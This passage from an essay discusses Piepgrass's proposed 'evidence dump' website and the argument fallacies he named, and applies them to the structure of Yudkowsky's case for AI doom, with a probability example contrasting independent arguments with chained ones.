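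Piepgrass concluded that his father trusted his own sources far more than his sons. In a comment under the essay, he argued that almost everyone, like his father, forms views mainly by deciding whom to believe, because nobody can check a subject like climate science from the ground up. Someone who did master the whole subject would have "tons of reliable knowledge, but it's nontransferable".

His remedy was a public website, which he called the "evidence dump". Users would post eyewitness accounts or short summaries of claims made elsewhere, and others could submit competing summaries and vote on their accuracy. Users could combine claims with explicit logic to reach a conclusion, which others could use as a premise in their own arguments. If the community decided that a source was unreliable, everything that relied on it would lose credibility too. Voters would judge whether a conclusion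 followed from its premises, rather than whether they liked it. Piepgrass also wanted the site to estimate how likely each idea was to be true, but admitted he was stumped on the algorithms.

In an early draft of the essay, Piepgrass also tried writing an argument about carbon dioxide in something close to legal language, with every qualification included so that nobody could reasonably contest it. He gave this up because "people don't want to read or write stuff like this". He still thought the caveats had to be kept somewhere, but he didn't know how to do it. He made a similar trade-off in the AI article when he dropped the technical terms.

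The proposal gained little support. Piepgrass called it "one of the least popular ideas around" and thought LessWrong liked it only slightly better than the EA Forum did. Commenters suggested that he work for a prediction site or improve Wikipedia instead. One said that forum readers want quick insights from sources they already know and trust, which fits his diagnosis. On LessWrong, much of the discussion became a dispute over who was to blame for the war in Ukraine, and Piepgrass complained that it was "just arguing", with no truthseeking that he could see.

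His short LessWrong posts deal with faults in arguments themselves. He calls one the "hidden motte-and-bailey". In an ordinary motte-and-bailey, someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the critic has gone. "Hidden" suggests that the audience doesn't notice the switch. Another fault is the "Gish fallacy". The name recalls the Gish gallop, the tactic of making more weak arguments than an opponent has time to answer. Piepgrass used the term "Gish gallop" for a four-page attack on vaccines that his father sent him. A user called quila objected that several independent arguments can validly support one conclusion.

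Piepgrass doesn't apply these ideas to AI doom, and he might reject the inferences made here. The motte-and-bailey closely fits one complaint about the List of Lethalities. Christiano and the reader who compared notes with him both thought that Yudkowsky shifts between "alignment is hard" and "nobody can solve alignment in time". The first claim is easy to defend, and a reader who has just accepted it may not notice being asked to accept the second.

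On the Gish fallacy, quila is right about the logic. A list of five points could be five independent arguments, any one of which would be enough, or five steps in a single argument, and the two lists look the same. If each independent argument has a 20% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 67%. But if each step has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%.

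Several points on Yudkowsky's list each rule out a way to avoid doom, such as building only a weak AGI. Doom is near-certain only if every such way fails, so a critic who shows that one might work has significantly weakened the case, even if the other points stand. An introduction for the public should clearly identify these points, which is hard to do in a loosely organized list.

People can also easily overestimate how independent their sources are. In the 2023 essay, Piepgrass asks whether hearing something from Alice and then from Bob counts as two pieces of evidence or one. If Bob got it from Alice, it's one. Likewise, a newcomer who reads three warnings about AI has only one piece of evidence if all three writers learned the argument from Yudkowsky.

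Piepgrass also complained that writers can't learn anything from downvotes. A low score doesn't show whether readers found a post wrong, confusing or dull, and each problem needs a different fix. He had asked EA Forum readers whether he had explained AI risk well, and he couldn't learn that from a score of 3. The commenter who mentioned consciousness at least told him which part to look at.
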